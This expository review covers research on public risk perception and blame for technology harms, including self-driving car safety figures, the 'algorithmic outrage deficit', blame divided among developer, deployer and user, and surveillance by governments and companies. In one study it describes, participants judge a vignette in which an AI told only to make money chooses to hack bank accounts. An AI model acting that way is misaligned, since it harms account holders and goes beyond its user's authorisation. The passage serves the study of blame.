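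In its defence, "The Social Amplification of Risk" (1988) offered a framework for organizing research and said openly that it might never predict anything. Parts of the framework can be tested against evidence. When Renn and colleagues applied it in 1992 to 128 hazardous events, the public response followed the number of people exposed more closely than the number hurt, though the opposite result was possible. This also fits the idea of signal value, that people react to what an event suggests about future harm, since those who were exposed but unhurt might be hurt next time. The framework as a whole is still better at describing a backlash afterwards than at predicting which incident will cause one.

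### Self-driving cars and human drivers

Cars are the most familiar dangerous technology. About 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024, roughly 1.2 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. Driverless cars use the same roads, but their technology is new and poorly understood.

Waymo, which operates the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, had driven 271 million miles without anyone at the wheel by September 2026 (Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*). At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance. Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes, including one in San Francisco in January 2025 in which a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo. But when the expected number is three, chance alone could easily produce anything from one to six. Nobody can yet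 tell from deaths alone how much safer the cars are, and the national rate is only a rough comparison because it includes fast rural roads, where Waymo does little driving.

Injuries are common enough to compare. Waymo calculated that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82 percent (Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026)). That implies about 185 such crashes instead of 1,026, or 0.7 per million miles instead of 3.8. Waymo puts the reduction in serious crashes at 95 percent (Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026)). These are Waymo's own calculations, and Loupia cautions that they depend on the method. An independent study of about 50 million miles found a smaller advantage, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human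 drivers (TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026)). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) noted that Austin, Texas, was an exception.

People want self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers before they will accept them. In 2019, Liu, Yang and Xu asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk, with some judging human drivers and others judging self-driving cars. The researchers then compared the risk levels that equal shares of each group accepted. To be tolerable, self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human drivers. Half of the respondents wanted traffic risk to be about one-hundredth of today's.

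| Measure | Reduction compared with human drivers | Times as safe |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes, independent study (TechSpot) | 68% | 3.2 |
| Injury-causing crashes, Waymo's figure (Slashdot) | 82% | 5.6 |
| Serious crashes, Waymo's figure (Carscoops) | 95% | 20 |

Waymo therefore meets the lower standard on its own figures and misses it on the independent one. No figure comes near the higher standard.

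Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan ran three studies with 4,566 participants, published in 2021, and identified two reasons people object to self-driving cars that are safer than the average driver. One is that people distrust an algorithm even when it performs better than a person. The other is that most people think they drive better than average, so such a car still seems less safe to them than their own driving. The second reason applies to people deciding whether to ride in the car, so it cannot explain why a pedestrian would object to one.

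In March 2018 an Uber test car with a human safety driver struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a crash with a self-driving car. Uber halted its tests in every city, and Arizona's governor barred the company from testing there. More than 6,000 other pedestrians died on American roads that year without changing any company's plans. Uber's fleet had driven perhaps three million miles, and one death over that distance is nearly 30 times the rate for human drivers. A single death is almost useless for measuring a rate, but it was still worth taking seriously because people had very little other evidence about whether the cars worked.

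### Where people place AI

Carbone and colleagues put generative AI on Slovic's map together with six older digital hazards. In April 2025 they surveyed 300 Italian workers, about half of them in IT. Each participant read a short definition of every hazard, rated how risky it was from 1 to 7, and then rated it on five dread scales and four unknown scales. Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025), in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, reported these averages:

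| Hazard | Overall risk | Dread | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of login details | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Browsing the internet | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

Generative AI was by far the most unknown hazard, both overall and in each of the four groups the researchers sorted participants into. Its dread score was in the middle of the range, and participants rated only browsing as less risky overall. If Slovic's pattern holds, people are unlikely to urgently want generative AI restricted, though the survey did not ask about regulation.

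The result is weak evidence about attitudes to AI in general. The definition described a tool that produces text, images and video, with ChatGPT as an example, so people who pictured a chatbot were not rating an autonomous weapon or a system that escapes control. Attitudes to AI vary a great deal with its use. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) reports that people accept AI that analyses crime patterns moderately well but mostly reject AI that sets prison sentences. The sample also represents the public poorly, because it consisted of workers in Italy, half of them IT staff.

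Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found in 2025 that people who read apocalyptic warnings about AI remained concerned about its present harms, according to the University of Zurich. The study tested whether talk of AI catastrophe raises so much dread that people stop caring about ordinary harms.

### Averages across hazards and differences between people

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued that the psychometric model seemed successful largely because of averaging. Slovic's group mostly averaged answers across participants before looking for relationships, which removed the disagreements between them. When Sjöberg analysed individual answers, the model explained only about a fifth of the variation in how risky people thought a hazard was. He also suspected that dread is partly a result of thinking something dangerous, in which case it cannot explain why people think so.

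In the Italian survey, dread accounts for about 56 percent of the variation in overall risk across the average scores for seven hazards, although seven points are too few for a precise estimate. Among individuals judging the same hazard, it accounts for 7 percent (social media) to 22 percent (generative AI). Unknown risk accounts for almost nothing.

Average ratings of hazards are the right data for explaining why reactors cause more alarm than swimming pools. But a backlash usually starts with a minority who care enough to protest or write to their representatives, and a hazard's average rating gives little idea of who they will be or how many. General temperament may partly explain who joins this minority. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), which sorts American adults into types by their views of AI, starts from the observation that people who feel threatened by one technology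 tend to feel threatened by others.

### Whether these fears are mistakes

Some economists and officials treat the gap between public fear and death rates as an error that governments should resist. Money spent on a frightening hazard that kills few people could save more lives elsewhere. Fear can also create danger. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown and startup are the riskiest phases of operation.

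Kasperson and colleagues think that a technical estimate of risk, which multiplies probability by damage, leaves out things people have good reason to care about. A hazard that kills 100 people every year has the same expected number of deaths as one with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 100,000 at once. But the second could destroy a whole city, and nobody has the thousand years of records needed to check that probability. Fairness and consent also matter, since the people who live beside a waste site rarely get most of the benefit and may never have agreed to it.

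These arguments justify some fears better than others. There are plausible reasons to treat a death differently if it occurs in a catastrophe or if the victim did not consent to the risk. Novelty justifies caution only while evidence is scarce, so it should matter less as a technology accumulates miles or years of use.

Driverless taxis are a difficult case for the argument from consent. Passengers choose to get in, but pedestrians and cyclists did not choose to share the road with the cars. Yet according to Waymo's figures, as Loupia reports them, the cars have reduced injuries most among pedestrians and cyclists. If a city kept the cars out for their sake, they would still share the road with human drivers, whom they did not choose either.

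## How people assign blame when a machine is involved

A danger can frighten people without making them angry at anyone. People tend to respond to a misfortune, such as a flood after a freak storm, with sadness, but they tend to be angry if the same flood comes from a dam whose owner ignored the cracks. Anger matters for a backlash because it gives people a reason to act against someone. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, cites earlier research that links moral outrage to punishing unfair behaviour and to collective action, and discrimination by companies to boycotts.

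A software failure can look like an accident or like someone's fault. The Post Office Horizon affair began with unexplained shortfalls and led to a mass petition against a former chief executive.

### What makes people blame someone

According to the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues, people assigning blame consider whether someone caused the harm and whether they did so on purpose. If the harm was intentional, blame depends on the person's reasons. If it was not, blame depends on whether the person had a duty to prevent the harm and was able to.

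Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this model in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, with 199 Americans acting as jurors in invented cases of harm involving generative AI. For pairs of parties that had caused harm unintentionally, the model predicted fairly well which one would get more of the blame, but it predicted the size of their shares poorly. When a juror's own answers put one party above the other on duty and ability to prevent the harm, the juror gave that party at least as much of the fault 84 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent if the same shares were shuffled at random. When a juror's answers were identical for both parties, their shares came within ten percentage points of each other only 37 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent by chance.

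Blame also depends on control and foreseeability. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked British and American participants to rate, from 0 to 100, how much they blamed an AI system that hacks bank accounts and how much they blamed its user. When the user had only asked the AI to make money and the AI chose to hack, participants gave the AI 74 and the user 50. They also thought the AI was better able to foresee the losses. When the user had ordered the hacking, they gave the user 87 and the AI 47.

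Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that an AI told a person to make money and the person decided to hack. The person scored 94 for blame, 20 points more than the AI had for the same decision. Carro and Lagnado suspect that people see a machine as less free to choose than a person, and so less in control of what it does.

Public anger also depends on whether people can picture someone involved. A named culprit gives them someone to blame, and a named victim makes the harm easier to feel. News reports of the Horizon rulings lacked such a victim.

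### The algorithmic outrage deficit

Bigman and colleagues ran eight studies of hiring discrimination, most of which compared reactions to a person and to an algorithm that did the same thing. In the basic version, participants read about an invented company that hires almost no women as software engineers. An audit traces the problem to the first stage of hiring, where applications are rated from one to five stars and only the best-rated go to a committee. Some participants read that a human resources specialist had rated women lower than men, and others that a self-learning algorithm had. The story resembles a real case at Amazon, which developed and then scrapped a tool that marked down résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain".

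The table gives the average answers. It leaves out the seventh study, which compared two descriptions of an algorithm.

| Study | Participants | What they rated | Person | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 230 Americans | Prejudice of the decision-maker (0–100) | 72.4 | 54.0 |
| 2 | 770 Americans | Outrage at the discrimination (0–100) | 73.4 | 61.1 |
| 3 | 458 Americans | Outrage at the company (0–100) | 60.2 | 64.5 |
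| 4 | 211 Americans | Negative view of the company (0–100) | 59.7 | 54.4 |
| 5 | 155 Norwegian technology workers | Outrage at the discrimination (1–7) | 6.60 | 6.16 |
| 6 | 783 people in the US and Canada | Outrage at the discrimination (1–7) | 5.85 | 5.52 |
| 8 | 225 men in the US and Canada | Company's liability for intentional discrimination (0–100) | 66.6 | 49.1 |

In every study by Bigman and colleagues that asked about the discrimination itself, people were less outraged when an algorithm was responsible. The paper calls this the **algorithmic outrage deficit**. In Study 4, companies that hired unusually many women also earned less praise if an algorithm had done the rating.

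The deficit is real but modest. In Study 2 it was 0.42 standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers are spread. In replications covering race, age and gender, it ranged from 0.26 to 0.80. The smallest figure comes from the largest and most representative sample, 1,503 people in the UK. At 0.26, a randomly chosen reader of the human version would be angrier than a randomly chosen reader of the algorithm version only about 57 percent of the time.

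In Studies 2 and 6, the first batch of participants showed no statistically significant gap in outrage, and the researchers then recruited more. Adding participants after checking the results makes a false positive more likely, but they announced the extra recruitment in advance, and the results held up under a stricter statistical test. The replications also make a chance result unlikely.

Bigman and colleagues think that people are less angry at algorithms because they see less prejudice in them. In Study 2, participants rated the algorithm 15.3 points less prejudiced than the human specialist, and each additional point of perceived prejudice went with 0.85 points more outrage. Multiplying the two gives 13 points, slightly more than the 12.3-point gap in outrage, so perceived prejudice could account for the whole gap. We can't tell from this whether the perceived prejudice or the outrage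 came first, though, because someone who is already angry may judge the culprit more harshly.

Study 6 tested the explanation more directly by changing who wrote the algorithm. When participants read that it came from a firm known for treating women badly, outrage averaged 5.83, almost the same as for the human. When it came from a firm founded by women that paid men and women equally, outrage fell to 4.96. This suggests that people can be as angry about an algorithm as about a person if they see human prejudice behind it. Bigman and colleagues acknowledge that participants may simply have disliked the sexist firm.

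The seventh study, of 737 Americans, fits the theory less well. The researchers described the algorithm either as a calculating tool or as something humanlike, with tastes and opinions of its own. The humanlike description raised perceived prejudice by 13 points. By the study's own estimates, that should have raised outrage by about 9 points, but outrage did not change. Bigman and colleagues suggest that people also forgive humanlike machines more readily, and that the two effects cancelled out. That is possible, but they proposed it after the result contradicted their prediction that outrage would increase.

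Familiarity with AI may not remove the deficit. Among the Norwegian technology workers, those who said they knew more about AI showed a larger gap between the human and the algorithm, and those who said they knew the least showed no gap.

Most participants were judging discrimination against other people, and those it harms may react differently. In the UK sample, men were clearly less outraged when an algorithm discriminated against women, while the difference among women was smaller and only borderline significant. In *Like Human, Like Algorithm*, Sarial-Abi and Giannetti (2026) studied racial minorities, women and older adults whose own group an algorithm had disadvantaged. These participants reacted more negatively to the company when the algorithm seemed to sort people into social groups as a human would, such as by using postcodes as a proxy for race. The research compared sources of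 algorithmic bias, so it does not settle whether a biased person would have angered them more. It does suggest that victims look for human habits in the machine, much as Bigman's participants looked for a sexist programmer.

### Why a Dutch experiment found no such gap

Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, registered their research questions in advance and asked 2,483 people in the Netherlands how responsible a public organization was for discrimination by an algorithm or by a human. Participants did not hold the organization less responsible when an algorithm had discriminated than when a human had.

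The experiments differ in country, sector and the questions participants answered. The Dutch had a particular reason to distrust official algorithms. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Algorithmic discrimination*, tens of thousands of families, many of them poor or with dual citizenship, had to pay back childcare benefits received over several years. Most of these families became impoverished, and more than a thousand children went into foster care. The Dutch data protection authority concluded that the system had processed data in a discriminatory way.

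The scandal may have changed how people think about such systems. *Human AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* reports that people were more inclined to follow advice that matched stereotypes about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 1,345 Dutch civil servants shortly after the scandal, they did not find this pattern, and they suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. The same could be true of the Dutch public, but nobody ran the responsibility experiment before the scandal, so there is no earlier result to compare. The outrage deficit also appeared in the UK and Norway, so it is not limited to Americans.

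The difference in what the studies measured better explains their results. Bigman's Study 2 measured anger at an act, while the Dutch experiment measured the responsibility of an organization, which is answerable for its choice of tools whether or not they have motives. When Bigman and colleagues measured anger at the company in Study 3, they also found no significant difference between the algorithm and human conditions after participants learned of the discrimination. Participants were initially angrier at the company that let an algorithm screen applicants (23.6 against 11.4), and the discrimination then raised their anger by less.

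Study 4 is the real exception to this. Its participants saw both companies side by side and judged the one with the algorithm about five points less harshly, perhaps because the comparison drew attention to the difference. Participants in Study 8 also held the company less liable when an algorithm had discriminated, but the scenario told them that liability required intentional prejudice, which people doubt that an algorithm has.

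If this reading is right, people will probably hold an organization responsible when it discriminates through software, but they will be somewhat less angry, which weakens the basis for protest.

The Dutch participants did hold the organization more responsible for algorithmic discrimination when it had developed the software itself than when an outside firm had. This gives public bodies a reason to buy software even when they could build it, but buying it does not reliably protect them from blame. Although Fujitsu supplied Horizon, the petition was against the former head of the Post Office, which had itself prosecuted the postmasters.

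### Officials who follow or overrule an algorithm

Whether the machine is used in the public or private sector might still matter if people expect more of public officials than of companies. But legal scholars have worried that officials will use algorithms to avoid blame. A judge who follows a risk score can point to it if a released defendant commits another crime, an excuse the judge would not have after overruling the score.

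In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy tested how an algorithm's advice affects the blame placed on public officials, using samples chosen to resemble the American population. Respondents read about a judge who gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian. In some versions the judge decides alone. In others, the judge follows or goes against a recommendation from an algorithm, a probation officer or both.

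In the first experiment, with about 2,800 respondents, the judge who followed the algorithm got more blame than the judge who decided alone, by 9 percent of the scale, and the judge who overruled it got more by 6 percent. Respondents also blamed the algorithm for its bad advice, but this did not reduce the judge's blame. The effects were small, and in a second experiment with 1,423 people they were too small to distinguish from chance. Neither experiment found evidence that an algorithm protects an official who relies on it from blame, or that overruling one brings a special penalty. Advice from an algorithm and from a probation officer had similar effects.

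Some respondents thought that a judge who agreed with the algorithm had given up the duty to decide, and they blamed the judge more for it. This view accounted for about two-thirds of the small effect that agreeing had on blame, though Ozer and colleagues warn that the estimate is fragile. When the judge overruled the algorithm, the respondents who trusted experts most assigned about 33 percent more blame than those who trusted them least.

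Judges may nonetheless expect an algorithm to protect them from blame. Ozer and colleagues cite Albright's research on bail in Kentucky, which found that a lenient recommendation from an algorithm made a lenient decision about 50 percent more likely in borderline cases. Albright attributes this to judges' belief that they will be blamed less for a bad outcome if they followed the recommendation. If so, they expect a tolerance from the public that these experiments did not find.

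### Blame divided between developer, deployer and user

An AI system usually has a developer and an organization that deploys it, and sometimes a separate person gives it instructions. This makes it hard to find the person responsible, which philosophers call the "problem of many hands".

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies with 1,153 people in total. In the first, a company's AI system rejects a job applicant called Taylor. Depending on the version, the system gives no reason, says that Taylor lacks experience, or says that it rejected her because she is a woman. In the other two studies, a hospital's AI system classes Taylor as a non-critical patient, with similar variations in the reason, and Taylor either gets medication or dies. Participants rated how much blame the system, its developer and the company or hospital deserved.

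Participants blamed both the developer and the organization heavily in every scenario. An ordinary explanation did not change how much they blamed anyone, which counts against the hope that explainable AI will make it easier to hold people responsible. A plainly discriminatory explanation increased blame for the developer and, to a lesser extent, the organization, but barely changed blame for the machine. This fits Bigman's account, since people seem to treat an openly sexist machine as evidence about the humans behind it.

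Real cases of algorithmic bias seldom include the kind of statement that raised blame in these studies, because a company that gave sex as its reason would be admitting to breaking the law. Amazon's tool, for example, penalized words that were more common in women's résumés.

The patient's death had its largest effect on blame for the hospital, while the discriminatory explanation had its largest effect on blame for the developer. Lima and colleagues suspect this is because developers control how a system reaches its decisions and hospitals control where it can do damage. In the third study, they tried to vary the developer's apparent control by telling some participants that the system had learned without explicit rules. This barely changed how autonomous participants thought the system was, so the role of control remains a hypothesis.

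Participants who considered the AI system a proper target of blame gave its developer slightly more blame than other participants did. But adding a second human party can reduce the blame on the first. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped safety tests to the bank-hacking story, blame ratings for the user fell, while those for the AI hardly changed.

Participants in those studies could give everyone a high score, but a court has to divide a fixed amount of fault and cannot legally assign any to a machine. Nguyen and colleagues studied how jurors reassign the fault they would have given the machine. Their jurors first divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the company deploying the AI, the user and the AI system. About 36 percent gave some fault to the AI in at least one case. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot legally bear fault, and asked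 them to divide the 100 percent again.

One juror first assigned 10 percent of the blame to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. Once the AI was no longer an option, the juror assigned 25 percent to the victim, 30 to the company and 45 to the user, more than doubling the victim's share and reducing the company's. Dividing the AI's 15 points among the other three in proportion to their original shares would have given the victim 12 percent, the company 47 and the user 41. If the company had answered for its AI as an employer usually does for an employee, its share would have risen to 55 percent.

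Such large shifts were uncommon. In 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the victim or the user, but only 26 verdicts shifted more to them than a proportional split would. The experiment had no group that answered twice without hearing about the law, so some of those changes may be ordinary inconsistency. Still, the victim has the most to lose from such shifts, because a larger share of the fault means less compensation.

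### The operator who takes the blame

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a system they barely control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, and the operator similarly protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

The postmasters were an extreme case. They could not inspect Horizon's code or its central records, yet the Post Office treated them as liable for any shortfall the system showed. The 2018 crash in Tempe is less clear-cut. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but they charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment. The police said the driver had been streaming a television programme, so some of the blame was fair. But Uber had given the driver the tedious job of watching a car that mostly drove itself,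 and inattention was predictable.

Experiments only partly support the idea that the nearest human takes the blame. Nguyen and colleagues cite one study in which people blamed the automated system less than the human when both had made a driving error, and another in which people blamed automated drivers more than human ones. In Carro and Lagnado's studies, the user took most of the blame only after ordering the harmful act. Operators are probably most likely to be blamed when people believe they were in charge, whether or not they were.

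### Whom news and drama blame

Participants in experiments read a paragraph that names everyone involved, but the public learns about most harms from the media, which may never mention the company. The Norman Lear Center at the University of Southern California examined how news and scripted entertainment in the United States, Britain and France portray the harms of social media. Of 76 television episodes and films, only six blamed technology companies, according to USC Annenberg's *The harms of social media are largely blamed on individuals*. Most presented the problem as personal weakness or a challenge for parents, and four proposed a systemic solution.

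In print news, by contrast, two-thirds of articles mentioned an underlying cause such as algorithms, monopoly power or lobbying. A third quoted a company spokesperson, but only 5 percent told the personal story of someone harmed by social media. Newspapers therefore presented possible culprits but few victims, whereas drama tended to show victims and leave out any corporate culprit. *Mr Bates vs The Post Office* was unusual in showing both.

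Luminate, which funded the study, has an interest in the result. Its campaigns and media lead said that coverage "largely lets tech giants off the hook", and the report urges writers to tell stories about corporate wrongdoing. Counting the episodes that blame a company is fairly objective, but saying that more should do so assumes that the companies are mainly at fault. Some of the evidence is also weak. The researchers note that television news rarely used terms such as "surveillance capitalism", but a reporter can blame a company without using academic vocabulary.

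The study also cannot show that this coverage changes whom people blame. Viewers may already hold the companies responsible, and more than 80 percent of those surveyed said they were at least potentially interested in dramas about social media harms.

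## Whether the public judges governments and companies differently

Governments and companies often do the same things with technology. Both track where people go and use software to decide who gets a benefit or a loan, and both sometimes do harm that way.

There is reason to expect more anger at governments than at companies, because a government can fine, arrest or deport people, and few people can move to another country to escape it. If the police misread a record of someone's movements, that person may spend a night in a cell, whereas an advertiser who misreads the same record shows them an irrelevant ad.

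But governments at least claim to act for the public, and voters can remove them, while companies collect data to make money. Customers' freedom to choose could increase or reduce public anger. People who signed up with a company may feel betrayed when it misuses their data, or they may quietly switch to a competitor instead of protesting. Some companies also hold data on people who have never heard of them and so have no account to close.

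### Changing only who collects the data

Asking people whether they trust governments or companies more with their data does not establish whether they judge the two differently, because each person may picture different data and a different use. A **factorial vignette survey** avoids this problem by specifying the details. Researchers write a template for a short scenario, and a computer fills in each blank at random. Because the details vary independently, researchers can estimate the effect of each one separately.

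*What Is It About Location?* (Martin and Nissenbaum, 2020) used this method with about 1,400 American adults from a nationally representative panel. In the basic scenario, somebody obtains location data and uses it to work out whether a person was at a particular place. The computer varied the collector, the source of the data (such as a phone, a fitness app or licence-plate readers) and the place (such as home, a clinic or a polling station). Each participant rated 30 scenarios on a slider from −100 ("definitely not OK") to +100 ("definitely OK").

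One group of participants saw only this basic version. A second group also read how long the tracking lasted, from a few minutes to a year. The last group read the duration and what the collector hoped to infer, such as whether someone at a liquor store had a drinking problem.

A commercial service such as the review site Yelp averaged about −47 in all three groups. The table gives the other collectors' scores relative to it, adjusted for the other details.

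| Collector | Place only | Place and duration | Place, duration and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | +46 | +33 | +10 |
| City emergency service | +42 | +17 | +4 |
| Family member | +34 | +23 | +19 |
| Data broker | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Employer | −3 | −8 | −1 |

The collector's identity affected the ratings more than any other detail. Participants were neutral on average about the FBI when they knew only the place, but its rating fell to −36 once they read what it would infer. The company's rating hardly changed. The rating for data brokers, which buy and sell personal information, stayed at about −50 whatever else participants read.

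Most likely, people guess why data is being collected from who is collecting it. They probably assume that the FBI is looking for a criminal, and they object more when the scenario describes something else. They already assume that a broker wants to sell the data, so stating this changes nothing. In a follow-up with about 300 people, the FBI scored +30 when the scenario mentioned no place and +12 when it named one.

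The inferences may have made the FBI look worse than a real investigation would. Because the computer combined details at random, some participants presumably had to judge the FBI for inferring how easily shoe advertisements would sway a shopper. Martin and Nissenbaum also removed anyone who put more than 25 of the 30 ratings at one end of the slider. This screens out careless participants, but may also have removed people who object to all tracking on principle.

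The same collector could be more or less acceptable depending on what it learned. *Consumer views on third-party uses of personal location data vary, study shows* (Martin, Roddel, 2020) reported that people minded less if an employer could tell they were at work than if it learned they had been to a protest. The technology made little difference. On a 200-point scale, participants rated licence-plate readers only three to seven points below social media posts as a source.

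### Trust in government and trust in the FBI

Martin and Nissenbaum also asked participants how much they trusted business and the federal government, again on a scale from −100 to +100. Those who read the basic scenarios gave business +3 and the government −23. Yet they were far more comfortable with the FBI having someone's location than with a company having it.

The order of the questions probably widened that trust gap. Participants rated business before the scenarios and the government after them, and in a pilot study trust in business was 14 points lower when the question came after the scenarios. Trust in business is still higher after subtracting those 14 points. So general distrust of the government did not extend to an agency that people associate with catching criminals, although participants who were more trusting overall objected less to tracking. According to Roddel's account,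 the survey took place in about 2018, so its scores are a poor guide to current trust in either institution.

The FBI's advantage may not extend to government in general. Liu and Lee's *Acceptance and self-protection in government, commercial, and interpersonal surveillance contexts* reports a 2021 survey that asked 356 American internet users how much they accepted various kinds of digital monitoring by government agencies, businesses and individuals. On a scale from 1 to 5, average acceptance was 2.41 for government, 2.49 for business and 2.00 for individuals. The difference between government and business was too small to distinguish from chance.

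Liu and Lee's wording may explain why their results differ from Martin and Nissenbaum's. "Government agencies" covers tax inspectors and immigration officers as well as the FBI. "Individuals" may have brought stalkers to mind, while Martin and Nissenbaum named parents, spouses and siblings. Liu and Lee also recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and their sample was about 80 percent white, so it is less representative of the public.

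Dutch research also suggests that people distinguish between parts of the state. *Understanding public acceptance of data collection by intelligence services in the Netherlands* (Oomens, van Wegberg and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier survey in which Dutch people worried less about data collection by law enforcement than by data brokers or local government agencies. They also worried less when the aim was to fight terrorism than when it was to reduce binge drinking.

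In Oomens and colleagues' vignette study of 1,423 Dutch citizens, an intelligence service collects the data in every scenario. The study therefore cannot compare governments with companies, and neither can the Dutch experiment on responsibility for algorithmic discrimination, which dealt only with public organizations. Participants' opinions did vary with the type of threat, the people under surveillance and how long the service kept the data, as well as with their trust in institutions and in the service's competence.

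### One programme described in eight ways

In June 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks, polls of Americans about the National Security Agency's surveillance gave contradictory results. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Republicans oppose, Democrats support NSA surveillance, poll says* (2013), Gallup found that 53 percent disapproved of the government compiling telephone and internet records. A Pew and *Washington Post* survey published two days earlier had found that 56 percent thought the agency's use of secret court orders to prevent terrorism was acceptable.

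Pew Research Center's *Government Surveillance* (2013) reports an experiment designed to explain such differences. In July, interviewers asked 2,002 adults whether they would favour the government collecting communications data. They randomly varied whether the question mentioned court approval, whether it mentioned anti-terrorism efforts, whether it described collecting content or only details such as times and phone numbers, and whether it described monitoring calls or emails.

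Mentioning court approval raised support by 12 points, and mentioning terrorism raised it by 9. Collecting only the details of communications was more popular than collecting their content, but whether they were calls or emails made no difference. Across the eight versions that remain when calls and emails are combined, support was 41 percent for the mildest, which covered only the details and mentioned both courts and terrorism, and 16 percent for the harshest, which covered content and mentioned neither.

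Each version of the question had only about 250 respondents, so the 25-point gap could easily be eight points wider or narrower. That is still a large gap for a change of a few words, since the government was the collector in every version. Depending on the wording, a pollster who asked only about government surveillance could have reported almost any level of support below half.

More people opposed than favoured the programme in all eight versions of the question. Yet in another Pew survey at about the same time, 50 percent approved of the government's actual data collection and 44 percent disapproved. Pew attributes the difference to the verb, because the experiment asked whether people *would* favour a programme and the other survey asked about one that was already running.

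Opinion of government surveillance also depends on who is in government, whereas a change of ownership rarely reverses how half the public views a company. Techdirt's *Majority Of Americans Okay With NSA Dragnet… Or, Wait, Not Okay* quotes Pew figures showing that 75 percent of Republicans accepted surveillance in January 2006, under George W. Bush, and 52 percent did in 2013, under Barack Obama. Republicans became less accepting even though the 2006 question was about listening to calls without court approval and the 2013 question was about a milder practice, obtaining phone records with court approval. Liu and Lee found that conservatives were the less accepting group in 2021, under Joe Biden, while a survey they cite from 2018, under Donald Trump, found conservatives more receptive.

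### Who can act against a government or a company

Opinion surveys measure how much people dislike a practice. Whether that dislike leads to a backlash also depends on who would gain from acting on it and what actions they can take.

A government faces opposition parties whose job is to find fault with it, and they can call hearings and campaign on what they find. This works badly when several parties share the blame. Horizon's faults persisted under Labour, coalition and Conservative governments, so each large party risked embarrassing its own former ministers by pursuing the subject. A company has no such opposition, and its competitors do not gain from its disgrace if the public blames the whole industry, as happened with Vacherin cheese.

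American courts also treat governments and companies differently. The constitutional ban on unreasonable searches binds the government but not private companies. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get long-term records of a phone's location from a phone company. Someone who objects to what the phone company does with those records has to rely on contract law or various consumer and privacy statutes.

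Governments can also keep their conduct secret by law and prosecute those who reveal it. Oomens and colleagues note that the public learns about intelligence work mostly from whistleblowers and from official reports, many of them partly blacked out. Companies have weaker ways to keep secrets, such as confidentiality clauses, but in most countries journalists cannot use freedom-of-information law to get a company's internal records.

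Companies are more exposed than government agencies to people who can withdraw their money or business. An intelligence agency gets its budget from the legislature whether or not the public likes it, but a company's shareholders can sell, its advertisers can go elsewhere, and its business partners can end a deal within days, all without proving that anyone broke the law. These groups often act to protect their own reputations, so modest public anger may be enough to make them leave.

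### When police use a company's cameras

Automated licence-plate readers involve both government and business, because police use them and a company runs the system. Seets (2026), in an analysis for Pew titled *What We Know*, reports that the cameras photograph every plate that passes. Linked cameras can reconstruct where a car has been over days or weeks. Flock Safety, the leading American supplier, estimates that its cameras helped with more than a million police investigations in 2025.

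Flock Safety tells cities that its customers own all their data and decide which other agencies may see it. The American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, points out that police can search a nationwide database of the readings and describes how Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses the system in deportations (ACLU). By February 2026, residents in various cities were urging local leaders to stop using the cameras, partly because they feared that federal agents were using local data to find immigrants (Michigan Public, 2026).

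Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity helps to explain this reaction. People judge a transfer of information by whether its content, subject, sender, recipient and conditions fit the norms of the setting. A town that buys cameras to find stolen cars has agreed to that use, but not to having the same photographs sent to someone else to search for immigrants.

A *Washington Post* investigation in August 2026 found that more than 50 police officers had been accused, charged or convicted of misusing plate readers, including to track former partners (Gioino, 2026, *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate*). These cases had named culprits and victims, which the general complaint about surveillance lacked.

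A majority supported police license plate readers in 2025, but a 2026 YouGov survey of 20,000 people found 46 percent against having them in their communities and 38 percent in favour (Slashdot's *As Backlash Grows, More Americans Now Oppose Automated Police License Plate Readers*). Navigator Research's *What the Flock?* (2026), a September poll by a progressive group, found that 62 percent of voters were concerned, including 55 percent of Republicans. Asked to pick their top three worries from a list of eight, about a third chose data collection on people not suspected of any crime, and similar shares chose collection without consent and government tracking of where people go. About a quarter chose stalking, so the widely reported stalking cases were not the main objection.

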